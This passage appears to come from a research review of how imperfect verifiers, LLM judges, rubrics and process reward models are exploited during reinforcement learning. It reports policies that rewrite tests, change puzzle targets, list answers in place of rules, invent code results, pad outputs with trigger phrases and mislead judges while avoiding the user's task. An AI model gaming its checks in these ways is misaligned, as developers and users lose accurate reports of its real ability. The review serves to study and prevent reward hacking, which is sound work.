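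METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Most of the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Even after adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included that patches didn't fix the reported problem, broke other code or were poorly written.

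The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected more of its passing patches because the core functionality didn't work. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in quality.

Training against a fixed test suite could produce this sort of shift, but the comparison can't show that it did, because the models differed in much more than their training on tests. The newest model dates from 2025. Quality also improved in some models even though the tests didn't measure it, perhaps because other parts of training rewarded it. The agents had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human developer normally would, so some of the faults may be easy to correct.

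Maintainers miss faults too, especially faults they would have to measure to find. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers accepted. Nine gave no significant improvement or made the software slower. Of 28 changes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so passing them couldn't show that the change had made any difference.

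## What happens when the verifier is itself a language model?

Many tasks have no tests or stored answers, so developers use a language model as the judge. During training, the judge can start to miss more of the policy's mistakes, even when the policy makes as many as before. Researchers reported a similar pattern in human evaluators in 2024, although later work cast doubt on the size of the effect.

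### Human evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward usually comes from a reward model that imitates people's ratings. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers, and another model to write programs. For the programs, they used passing two simple tests as a stand-in for human approval. People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

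Accuracy barely improved, but people accepted more of the mistakes. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% when training used a reward model built for the task, and from 47% to 70% when it used a general one. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. Wen and colleagues compared only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so a shift toward harder questions can't explain the increase.

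Training also changed the kinds of mistakes the model made. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within the same argument. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, but they contained invented evidence or subtle errors about cause and effect. Its wrong programs became harder to read and had fewer of the common slips that people look for first, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote.

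*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious faults in the set-up. The training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not see the story. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could respond only to how an argument sounded.

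Chandna and colleagues reran the story experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full context and used a newer base model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved but did not fall. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know how much harder the mistakes become to judge under ordinary RLHF.

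### A judge's pass rate rises while accuracy stays flat

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a similar test on language-model judges, using GSM8K school arithmetic problems. A Qwen3 model wrote four answers to each training question and judged them without seeing a reference answer. Training used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes an accepted answer more likely relative to a rejected answer to the same question. As a hidden check, Zhou compared each final answer with the reference answer.

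On 1,319 test questions, the 4-billion-parameter judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy barely changed, going from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The model in training was also the judge, so it might simply have become more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou froze a copy of the starting judge and used it to grade wrong answers from before and after training. This comparison covered 128 questions.

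| Model size | Frozen judge's miss rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 8 billion | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.89 |

The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the mistakes themselves had become more likely to pass the same judge. This differs from run A in the first section, where the miss rate rose only because training removed the mistakes that the tests caught. In Zhou's main experiment, accepted errors grew from about 51% to 72% of all the 4B model's answers. After training, the accepted mistakes were shorter on average and had a tidy structure but wrong arithmetic.

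A control run used the same training method, DPO, but rewarded answers that matched the stored answer. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy stayed nearly constant. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's reward, not from DPO itself.

It is less obvious why accuracy did not improve under the judge. Before training, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. According to the rule in *Rate or Fate?*, which applies to a simplified version of GRPO, wrong answers should have become rarer. One possible reason they did not is that the policy rarely wrote both right and wrong answers to the same question. If all four answers to a question are wrong, training on the judge's scores can only replace one mistake with another. The training was also short, with 128 questions in each round.

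When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the judge's miss rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in three of five runs, but did not rise in the other two. The outputs became longer in the three affected runs, whereas Qwen's accepted mistakes had become shorter, so a developer couldn't rely on length to detect the change.

### Why the gap cannot exceed one minus accuracy

Let A be the policy's accuracy, m the judge's miss rate and f its false rejection rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − f of the right answers and a share m of the wrong ones, so

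pass rate = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)m

Subtracting the true accuracy gives the amount by which the judge overstates it:

gap = (1 − A)m − A·f

The gap is at most 1 − A, because the miss rate can't exceed 1 and the false rejection rate can't be negative. This bound applies to any verifier that accepts or rejects outputs, since a verifier can't wrongly accept more answers than the policy gets wrong. Zhou's 4B model started with an accuracy of 20.9%, so the gap could reach about 79 percentage points if accuracy did not change. After training, the gap was 73.5 points.

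Zhou deliberately kept the accuracy low by turning off the policy's extended reasoning and asking for a brief structured answer. Qwen3-4B can solve about 93% of these problems when it works through them as a solver. When the policies could reason normally, they started with accuracies of 76–88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The 74-point gap is therefore evidence of what can happen when a policy makes many mistakes, and shouldn't be used to predict the results of ordinary training on school arithmetic.

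Harder tasks can produce low accuracy without any such restriction. On recent programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B could reason normally but solved only about 30%. When it acted as the judge, its pass rate was 27.5 points too high even before training. Zhou then used the judge for best-of-N, counting all candidates in a slightly different way. As the number of candidates increased from one to 16, the judge's overestimate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

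A high error rate makes a large gap possible but doesn't guarantee one. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B was 64% accurate, so the gap could be at most 36 points, but before training it was only about 9 points.

The miss rate can also be high when the gap is small. In one of the runs with normal reasoning, Qwen3-4B started at 83.6% accuracy and ended with a gap of 8.6 points, yet the judge accepted 54% of the remaining mistakes. For a policy that is right 99% of the time, the gap would be at most one point even if the judge accepted every mistake. The pass rate would then be a good estimate of accuracy, even though the judge would catch none of the errors.

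### Mistakes that also fool other judges

The policy might have learned the quirks of one judge, in which case a different judge would catch its mistakes. Zhou had several other models, none of which had supplied the reward, grade the 4B policy's answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training | Right answers accepted, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% → 91% | 96% → 97% |
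| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 95% → 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 97% → 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 75% → 65% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three must accept | 44% → 55% | 75% → 64% |

The Qwen and Gemma judges accepted the policy's wrong answers much more often after training. Llama's miss rate rose less, but Llama also accepted fewer right answers, so its verdicts ended up nearly uninformative. The table shows the run in which the panel's miss rate rose least. Averaged over three runs, the panel's miss rate rose from 44% to 65%. On 117 questions, no member of the panel had accepted the policy's answer before training, but all three accepted its wrong answer afterwards.

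Using the panel as the reward raised its miss rate from 41% to 73% and the miss rate of a 14B judge outside the panel from 56% to 85%. Accuracy did not change.

Zhou gives a mathematical reason why combining judges may not help. The argument assumes that all the judges respond to the same signs of plausibility, and that each is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. A policy that strengthens those signs then makes every judge more likely to accept. No voting rule can then reduce the panel's miss rate, as long as an extra vote to accept never causes the panel to reject.

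### Why a judge should answer first

As the judge, Qwen3-4B still missed 71.9% of the trained policy's mistakes when told to solve the problem itself and to reject an answer when unsure. Zhou then required the judge to write its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only if the two matched. The miss rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer in both cases.

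If the judge works out its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This can't happen more often than the judge is wrong, so

miss rate ≤ 1 − s

where s is the judge's accuracy as a solver on problems the policy gets wrong. With s at about 0.93, the limit is 0.07. The measured rate is lower still, because two wrong solutions often have different answers. The rate of 0.719 under the other prompt is more than ten times the limit, so the judge can't have been comparing the policy's answer with an independent answer of its own. Zhou calls this anchoring, meaning that the answer on display influences the judge's own solution.

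A judge that solves each problem before grading acts much like an answer checker whose references are right 93% of the time. When Qwen3-4B solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers, it accepted 97% of the right answers and about 1% of the wrong ones. Zhou also used this version of the judge as the training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, although the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

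Some of the improvement may come from giving the judge more tokens for reasoning. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems independently could use 2,048 tokens with reasoning turned on, while the ordinary judge had 256. Giving both judges the same reasoning budget would show how much solving the problem first matters by itself.

The method also requires a judge that can solve the problem. On the programming tasks, having the judge answer first reduced the best-of-16 gap from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method is harder to apply to essays or medical explanations, because two good responses won't match exactly.

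### Judges with a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer has an easier task, because it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Huang and colleagues compared such judges with rule-based checkers in mathematics.

Rule-based checkers reject more correct answers as policies improve. They accepted only 78% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers on the hardest mathematics set. In general science, one checker accepted 47%.

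Huang and colleagues had a small language model review the answers that the rules rejected. Trained with this hybrid verifier, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rules alone. This review added about a quarter to the training time.

They also fine-tuned the small judge on verification examples. Among the answers that the rules had rejected, it then recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. Yet after about 450 steps of training the policy against this judge, the reward surged while GPT-4o, the hidden check, gave the policy's answers lower grades. A policy that drifts this way can end up producing crude outputs, such as empty answers, as well as convincing mistakes.

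The verifier xVerify held up better. It is discriminative, meaning that it gives its verdict directly, whereas a generative verifier first writes text, often including its reasoning. Throughout training with xVerify, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's grades. Huang and colleagues suggest that the text a generative verifier writes gives the policy more to influence, and that training on simple verdicts teaches a discriminative verifier to ignore irrelevant wording.

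Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, reproduced the main contrast with a smaller policy. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original version in only one, although the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%). The policy never learned to exploit a small version of xVerify.

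They also tried to predict which weakness a policy would exploit first. For each type of crude output, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by the judge's miss rate on it. The product measures how often that output will earn reward at the start of training. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the type with the highest product spread first. The type with the highest miss rate spread first in only six. A judge's worst weakness may therefore matter less than a milder one that the policy already triggers often.

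Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted mistake is often the only output in its group to earn reward. The policy almost never produced such mistakes on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to produce them occasionally. Without this fine-tuning, three runs against the most vulnerable judge showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. The results are therefore better evidence of which exploit spreads first than of how often one arises in ordinary training.

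### Process reward models and style

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The only reward was the score from a process reward model, which they kept fixed during training.

With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the increase came from style. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems from AIME 2025, keeping the mathematics the same, and scored them again.

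| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. In a separate test, rewording ordinary solutions lowered the score of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. The 0.169 drop therefore probably reflects a style the policy learned because it earned reward.

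The remaining 57% of the gain survived the rewording, so it came from something other than surface style. It doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because almost all the answers were still wrong. Tiwari and colleagues describe the trained policy's solutions as elaborate but flawed. When trained against a second process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the policy ended up writing text without any mathematics, with a reward of 1.0 and an accuracy of zero.

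These problems were far too hard for the policy, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. On easier problems, rewarding steps might improve accuracy before the policy can gain more reward by changing its style. The experiment doesn't show where that change would occur.

### Rubric judges and incomplete criteria

For open-ended questions, developers can give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge.

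Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models from different companies as the hidden check. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel models rejected it.

| Wrong share of new credits | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
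| Strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar increase on medical questions when trained against the weak judge.

The share of wrong credits can rise even when the policy gains no more of them than before. For example, if it gains 61 right credits and 39 wrong ones early in training, and later gains 21 right and 39 wrong, the wrong share rises from 39% to 65% only because real improvements have become rarer. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge,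 the score kept improving.

The kinds of wrong credit hardly changed. About a third were for responses that met only part of a criterion, such as giving one of two required facts. Another third were for content the judge inferred but the response never stated. The rest were for responses on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. This fits the idealized filter, which preserves the relative frequencies of accepted errors on each problem, but the categories are broad, so changes within them could have gone unnoticed.

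A rubric can also leave out faults that matter. The panel preferred the policy trained against the strong judge to the original model on 86% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but it preferred the original model on 78% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Even a judge that applied such a rubric perfectly could reward a response with new factual mistakes.

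Each configuration had only one training run, and the panel could share blind spots with the training judges. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more controlled approach by injecting known biases into a judge.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons at length might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general user requests, most of which have no single right answer. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some judges gave a score from 0 to 9 directly, while others learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before giving a score.

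Every judge that scored directly, without reasoning first, failed, at sizes from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The policies eventually earned near-maximum scores from the judge used in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the decline. xVerify also gives a verdict without reasoning, so its resistance probably depends partly on having a reference answer and a narrower task.

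For policies trained with the reasoning judges, scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, especially after 700 to 1,000 steps. The higher scores did not reflect better responses in the 100 examples Liu and colleagues inspected from one Llama-3.1-8B policy. That policy consistently avoided the user's task and added text that misled the judge about the quality of the response. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not solve the problem.

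The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. The policy won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons against a baseline model, close to the 92% won by o3, a far more capable model. A developer who used either gpt-oss-120b or this benchmark as a hidden check would have concluded that training had worked very well.

Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary outputs did not predict which judges would fail in this way. A 4B reasoning judge trained without imitation scored 85.1 for agreement, where 100 is perfect, and policies trained with it earned high scores only from that judge. One trained with imitation scored 85.9, and its policies also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b. A 14B judge that scored directly using a rubric had the highest agreement of the three, 89.7, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies trained with it still fell.

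The smaller judge may have picked up gpt-oss-120b's blind spots by imitating its reasoning. Or imitation may have removed the smaller judge's own weaknesses, leaving only those the two models shared. Neither explanation fully accounts for the result with GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judge or the policy. Like the mistakes in Zhou's experiments, these outputs exploited a weakness common to judges from different developers.

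## Does training select old mistakes or teach new ones?

Researchers disagree about the origin of the errors that a verifier accepts from a trained policy. Some think the starting model already made these errors, and training only makes them a larger share of the mistakes that remain. Others think training amplifies errors that were rare at the start, or leads the policy to errors that nobody would have seen before training.

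The idealized filter helps to separate these views. It keeps the ratio of correct outputs to accepted errors fixed on each problem, and Zhang's runs with weak tests roughly fit it. When the verifier accepts every correct output, filtering divides the starting accuracy by the starting pass rate, so accuracy can't fall. If accuracy does fall during training with such a verifier, filtering can't be the whole explanation.

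Training can reward an output only after the policy produces it, so strictly, every error the verifier accepts starts with a nonzero probability. The practical questions are how small that probability can be and whether training raises it faster than the probability of a correct output.

### Random errors mostly slow training down

Some of the support for the first view comes from experiments that flip a verifier's verdicts at random. Suppose the verifier misses a share m of wrong outputs and rejects a share f of correct ones, whatever they contain. Correct outputs then earn an average reward of 1 − f and wrong ones earn m, so the difference is

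J = 1 − f − m

A perfect verifier has J = 1. If m and f are both 0.2, J is 0.6, which weakens the training signal but doesn't change its direction. All wrong outputs get the same average reward, so the policy can't increase its reward by switching from one type of mistake to another.

*Rate or Fate?* predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to J, so learning stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. Gupta and Joshi report the paper's results for code generation at J = 0.3. The trained policy scored 16.0 when most of the verifier's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a policy trained without verifier errors.

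*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026), by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, used unit tests as the verifier. When all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups were flipped, the best validation score stayed within two points of a run with no flipped verdicts. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Replacing the tests with a language model did more harm when the model was small. The best score was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. The small verifier's errors were probably not random.

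Tolerance for random errors also depends on the policy. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, not far below its 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards flipped on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers tend to err in repeatable ways, which a policy can learn to trigger or avoid. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to a perfect verifier and measured the effect. The problems were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 256 answers per step.

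| Errors added to the verifier | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model, before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
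| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The random errors and the format-based rejections delayed learning but usually lowered final performance only slightly. Accepting near misses led to a plateau. By about step 50 the verifier accepted almost every answer, so most groups had no differences in reward and the policy had little to learn from. Rewarding "Certainly" also led to a plateau, because the policy put the word at the start of solutions that were mostly sound.

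With "python", accuracy collapsed to far below its starting level. The policy learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. Selection alone can't explain this, because the verifier accepted every correct answer. The policies that plateaued are less informative, since they finished well above their starting accuracy.

Even the collapse depended on a habit the model already had. When Egashira and colleagues used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never wrote "python" during training, it learned about as well as with a perfect verifier.

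One experiment came closer to teaching a new behaviour. The verifier rejected any answer that a language detector classified as English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen3 learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3 learned to insert repetitive English words that made the detector misclassify the text. Both models later improved at arithmetic. The starting models must have produced a few such outputs by chance, but a test of ordinary size would probably have missed those from OLMo3.

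### Why some phrases ruin training

To explain why "python" did so much more harm than "Certainly", Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They score the starting model's outputs with the perfect verifier, calculate each output's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the outputs containing the trigger. The average is positive if the trigger tends to appear in correct answers and negative if it tends to appear in wrong ones.

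They then trained one model for each of 51 three-word phrases, with a verifier that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Phrase the verifier accepts | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
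| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

The most harmful phrase was "Reason step by", which was common and had a negative conditional advantage. It comes from the instructions, and the policy ended up repeating them instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but was half as common, and the policy learned to answer correctly without it. Phrases associated with correct answers spread even when they started out less common. Once they appeared in every output, every output passed and learning stopped.

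Gupta and Joshi summarize this result by saying that damage follows the conditional advantage multiplied by the starting frequency. The four runs show that both factors matter, but not that their product predicts the outcome. The products for "reason step by" and "let me verify" differ only by a factor of two, yet one run collapsed and the other almost matched clean training. The outcome seems to depend more on whether a misleading phrase spreads before correct answers become common. All 51 phrases started at frequencies between 5% and 15%, so the experiment provides little evidence about triggers that a model produces once in a million attempts.

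How much the policy exploits the trigger also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the verifier accepted "python" outputs only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the trigger at all. A likely reason is that an output gains probability only while its chance of acceptance is higher than the policy's pass rate. Correct answers always passed, so they could eventually become more common than "python" outputs, which sometimes failed.

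The verifier's starting miss rate poorly predicted how much training would harm the policy. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the near-miss verifier to tolerate errors on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained policies were worse, especially OLMo. The one-sided tolerance probably taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

### Adding a perfect verifier at intervals

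Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional correct rewards could prevent the damage. Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps was enough to turn the plateaus into delays. With "python", accuracy still collapsed, but more slowly. Using the perfect verifier every second step prevented the collapse.

In most cases the policy kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the flawed verifier's miss rate still rose to 100%. The flawed verifier was then harmless because it gave every output the same reward, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. Training can therefore go well despite a high miss rate, provided that some other reward penalizes the mistakes.

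### Listing answers instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a loophole that works on every problem in a benchmark. Each task describes several trains and states which ones go east. The model has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", and write it as a short logic program. A simple verifier runs the program and checks whether it labels the trains correctly. The loophole is that a model can pass by listing the answers, such as "train 0 goes east" and "train 1 goes west", instead of finding a rule.

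Helff and colleagues' stricter verifier, which they call an isomorphic check, renames the trains and cars and runs the same program again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of specific trains fails because the names in it no longer match any train. They count a program as a shortcut if it passes the simple check and fails the strict one.

Each model attempted 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 used 4 shortcuts and the smaller GPT-5 nano used 368, with half of those 368 on the hardest quarter of the tasks. GPT-5 mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Some programs looked like rules but actually listed the eastbound trains by naming each one's individual cars. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR, used no shortcuts.

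The comparison between models is only suggestive. OpenAI has not published how it trained these models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which ones had gone through RLVR. Two Olmo 3 models known to have gone through RLVR also used no shortcuts, but Olmo 3.1, a version of the larger one with longer RLVR training, used 13.

Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the simple verifier and one with the strict verifier. In the run with the simple verifier, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The simple score then kept rising while the strict score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the run with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Training with the simple verifier therefore caused the shortcuts,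 but the experiment doesn't establish whether the model ever wrote them before this training.

A sudden divergence halfway through a run can come from a shortcut that the policy was already using occasionally at the start. Suppose a shortcut starts at one output in 10,000 and its odds double every 20 steps. It would stay below 1% of outputs for the first 130 steps and reach half of them after about 265. A developer looking at average scores would not notice it for much of that time.

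### Cheating seeded by a few examples

A model can also pick up mistakes before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a number puzzle in two Python files. One file holds the numbers and the target, and the model must fill in an expression that reaches the target. The other file tests the expression. The model can edit both files, so it can change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything. The researchers kept the original puzzle as a hidden check and counted an output as hacking if it passed the edited test without solving that puzzle.

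Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight instruction-tuned models directly with GRPO. Only two learned to hack, and the other six improved at the puzzle. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before training them again. They had kept only solutions that passed the tests, a common way of cleaning training data, but about 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks.

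The fine-tuned models almost never hacked at first. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80–90%, and both exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Some models stopped solving puzzles they could solve before, which selection alone would not cause.

Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned models on sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Models trained on more hacks began hacking sooner, but Llama-3.2-3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time at all three levels. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the larger set to which this model had responded weakly, so the share of hacks seems to have mattered more than their number.

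The fine-tuning examples may also determine which hack a policy learns. Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that hacked without fine-tuning, always changed the target to a number it could reach. This compares only one model of each kind, and the two models also differ in size.

Both views are partly right about this experiment. Fine-tuning supplied the mistake, and reinforcement learning then increased it far beyond its initial share.

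### Mistakes accepted on one problem or on many

Li and colleagues propose that shared parameters explain the conflicting results. Rewarding a mistake on one problem can make the model more likely to make it on others, and penalizing it can make the model less likely to. Whether training makes the mistake more common therefore depends on the number of problems where the verifier accepts it.

Let V be the policy's pass rate, assumed equal on all problems, and let u be the share of problems on which the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer. Where the verifier accepts this answer, its reward is 1 and the average is V, so it is above average by 1 − V. Where the verifier rejects it, it is below average by V. If the model gives this answer equally often everywhere, the average push across all problems is

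u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

Shared parameters therefore tend to push the wrong answer up if u is greater than V and down if u is smaller. Suppose the verifier accepts the wrong answer on 60% of problems (u = 0.6). The push is +0.1 when the pass rate V is 50% and −0.2 when it is 80%, so training could amplify a mistake early in a run and suppress it later. The overall miss rate does not appear in the formula.

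Real models don't give the same wrong answer equally often on every problem, and updates on some problems affect each other more than others. Li and colleagues therefore weight each problem. For a wrong answer h and a problem x, the weight of another problem x′ is

w(x′) = K(x, x′) · π(h | x′)

Here π(h | x′) is the probability that the policy answers x′ with h, and K(x, x′) measures how much an update to h on x′ also changes its probability on x. The effective share is then

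u_eff = (sum of w over problems where the verifier accepts h) / (sum of w over all problems)

and the threshold becomes u_eff > V. In words, shared parameters push a mistake up when enough of the model's tendency to make it lies on problems where the verifier accepts it.

This describes only one of the influences on how common a mistake becomes. Correct answers compete with the mistake on each problem, and Li and colleagues found other effects of similar size. The threshold therefore indicates a direction but doesn't predict the point at which a mistake will start to become more common.

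### The 64-problem experiment

Li and colleagues tested the idea with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that learned to multiply single digits from 2 to 9. This gives 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, few enough to calculate the probability of every answer exactly. On each problem the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others groups of up to all 64 problems shared one. The verifier's miss rate on a fixed set of answers was the same throughout.

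The starting model was right 44% of the time. Averaged across problems, 12.8% of its answers that passed the verifier were wrong, and the filter would leave that share unchanged. The table shows the change after training, averaged over ten runs per setting.

| Training method | Wrong answer accepted on 1 problem | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (a standard optimizer), learning rate 0.001 | −10.4 points | +2.8 points |
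| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |
| Plain gradient descent | about −8 points | about +87 points |

Accepted errors always ended higher when the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem. To check that shared parameters were the cause, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, and the number of problems no longer mattered. With the same wrong answer accepted on all 64 problems, the separate copies reduced accepted errors by 9 points and reached 95.9% accuracy.

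The result depends heavily on the learning rate. At 0.001, the increase of 2.8 points is smaller than its standard error of 5 points, and accepted errors rose in only five of the ten runs. At 0.003, they rose in all ten. The verifier's reward was almost the same at both rates, so a developer would have little reason to prefer the lower one. At 0.01, training amplified even the mistakes accepted on a single problem, and accuracy in those runs fell to 27.5%.

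The starting model's tendencies also matter. In a separate test, Li and colleagues changed only the verifier. The starting model gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on every problem, so each problem where the verifier rejected that answer made the model less likely to give it. Training suppressed the mistake even when the verifier accepted it on half the problems.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model returned accepted errors to their initial share, as the filter predicts. This prevented training from suppressing mistakes that the verifier accepted on only one problem, so accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

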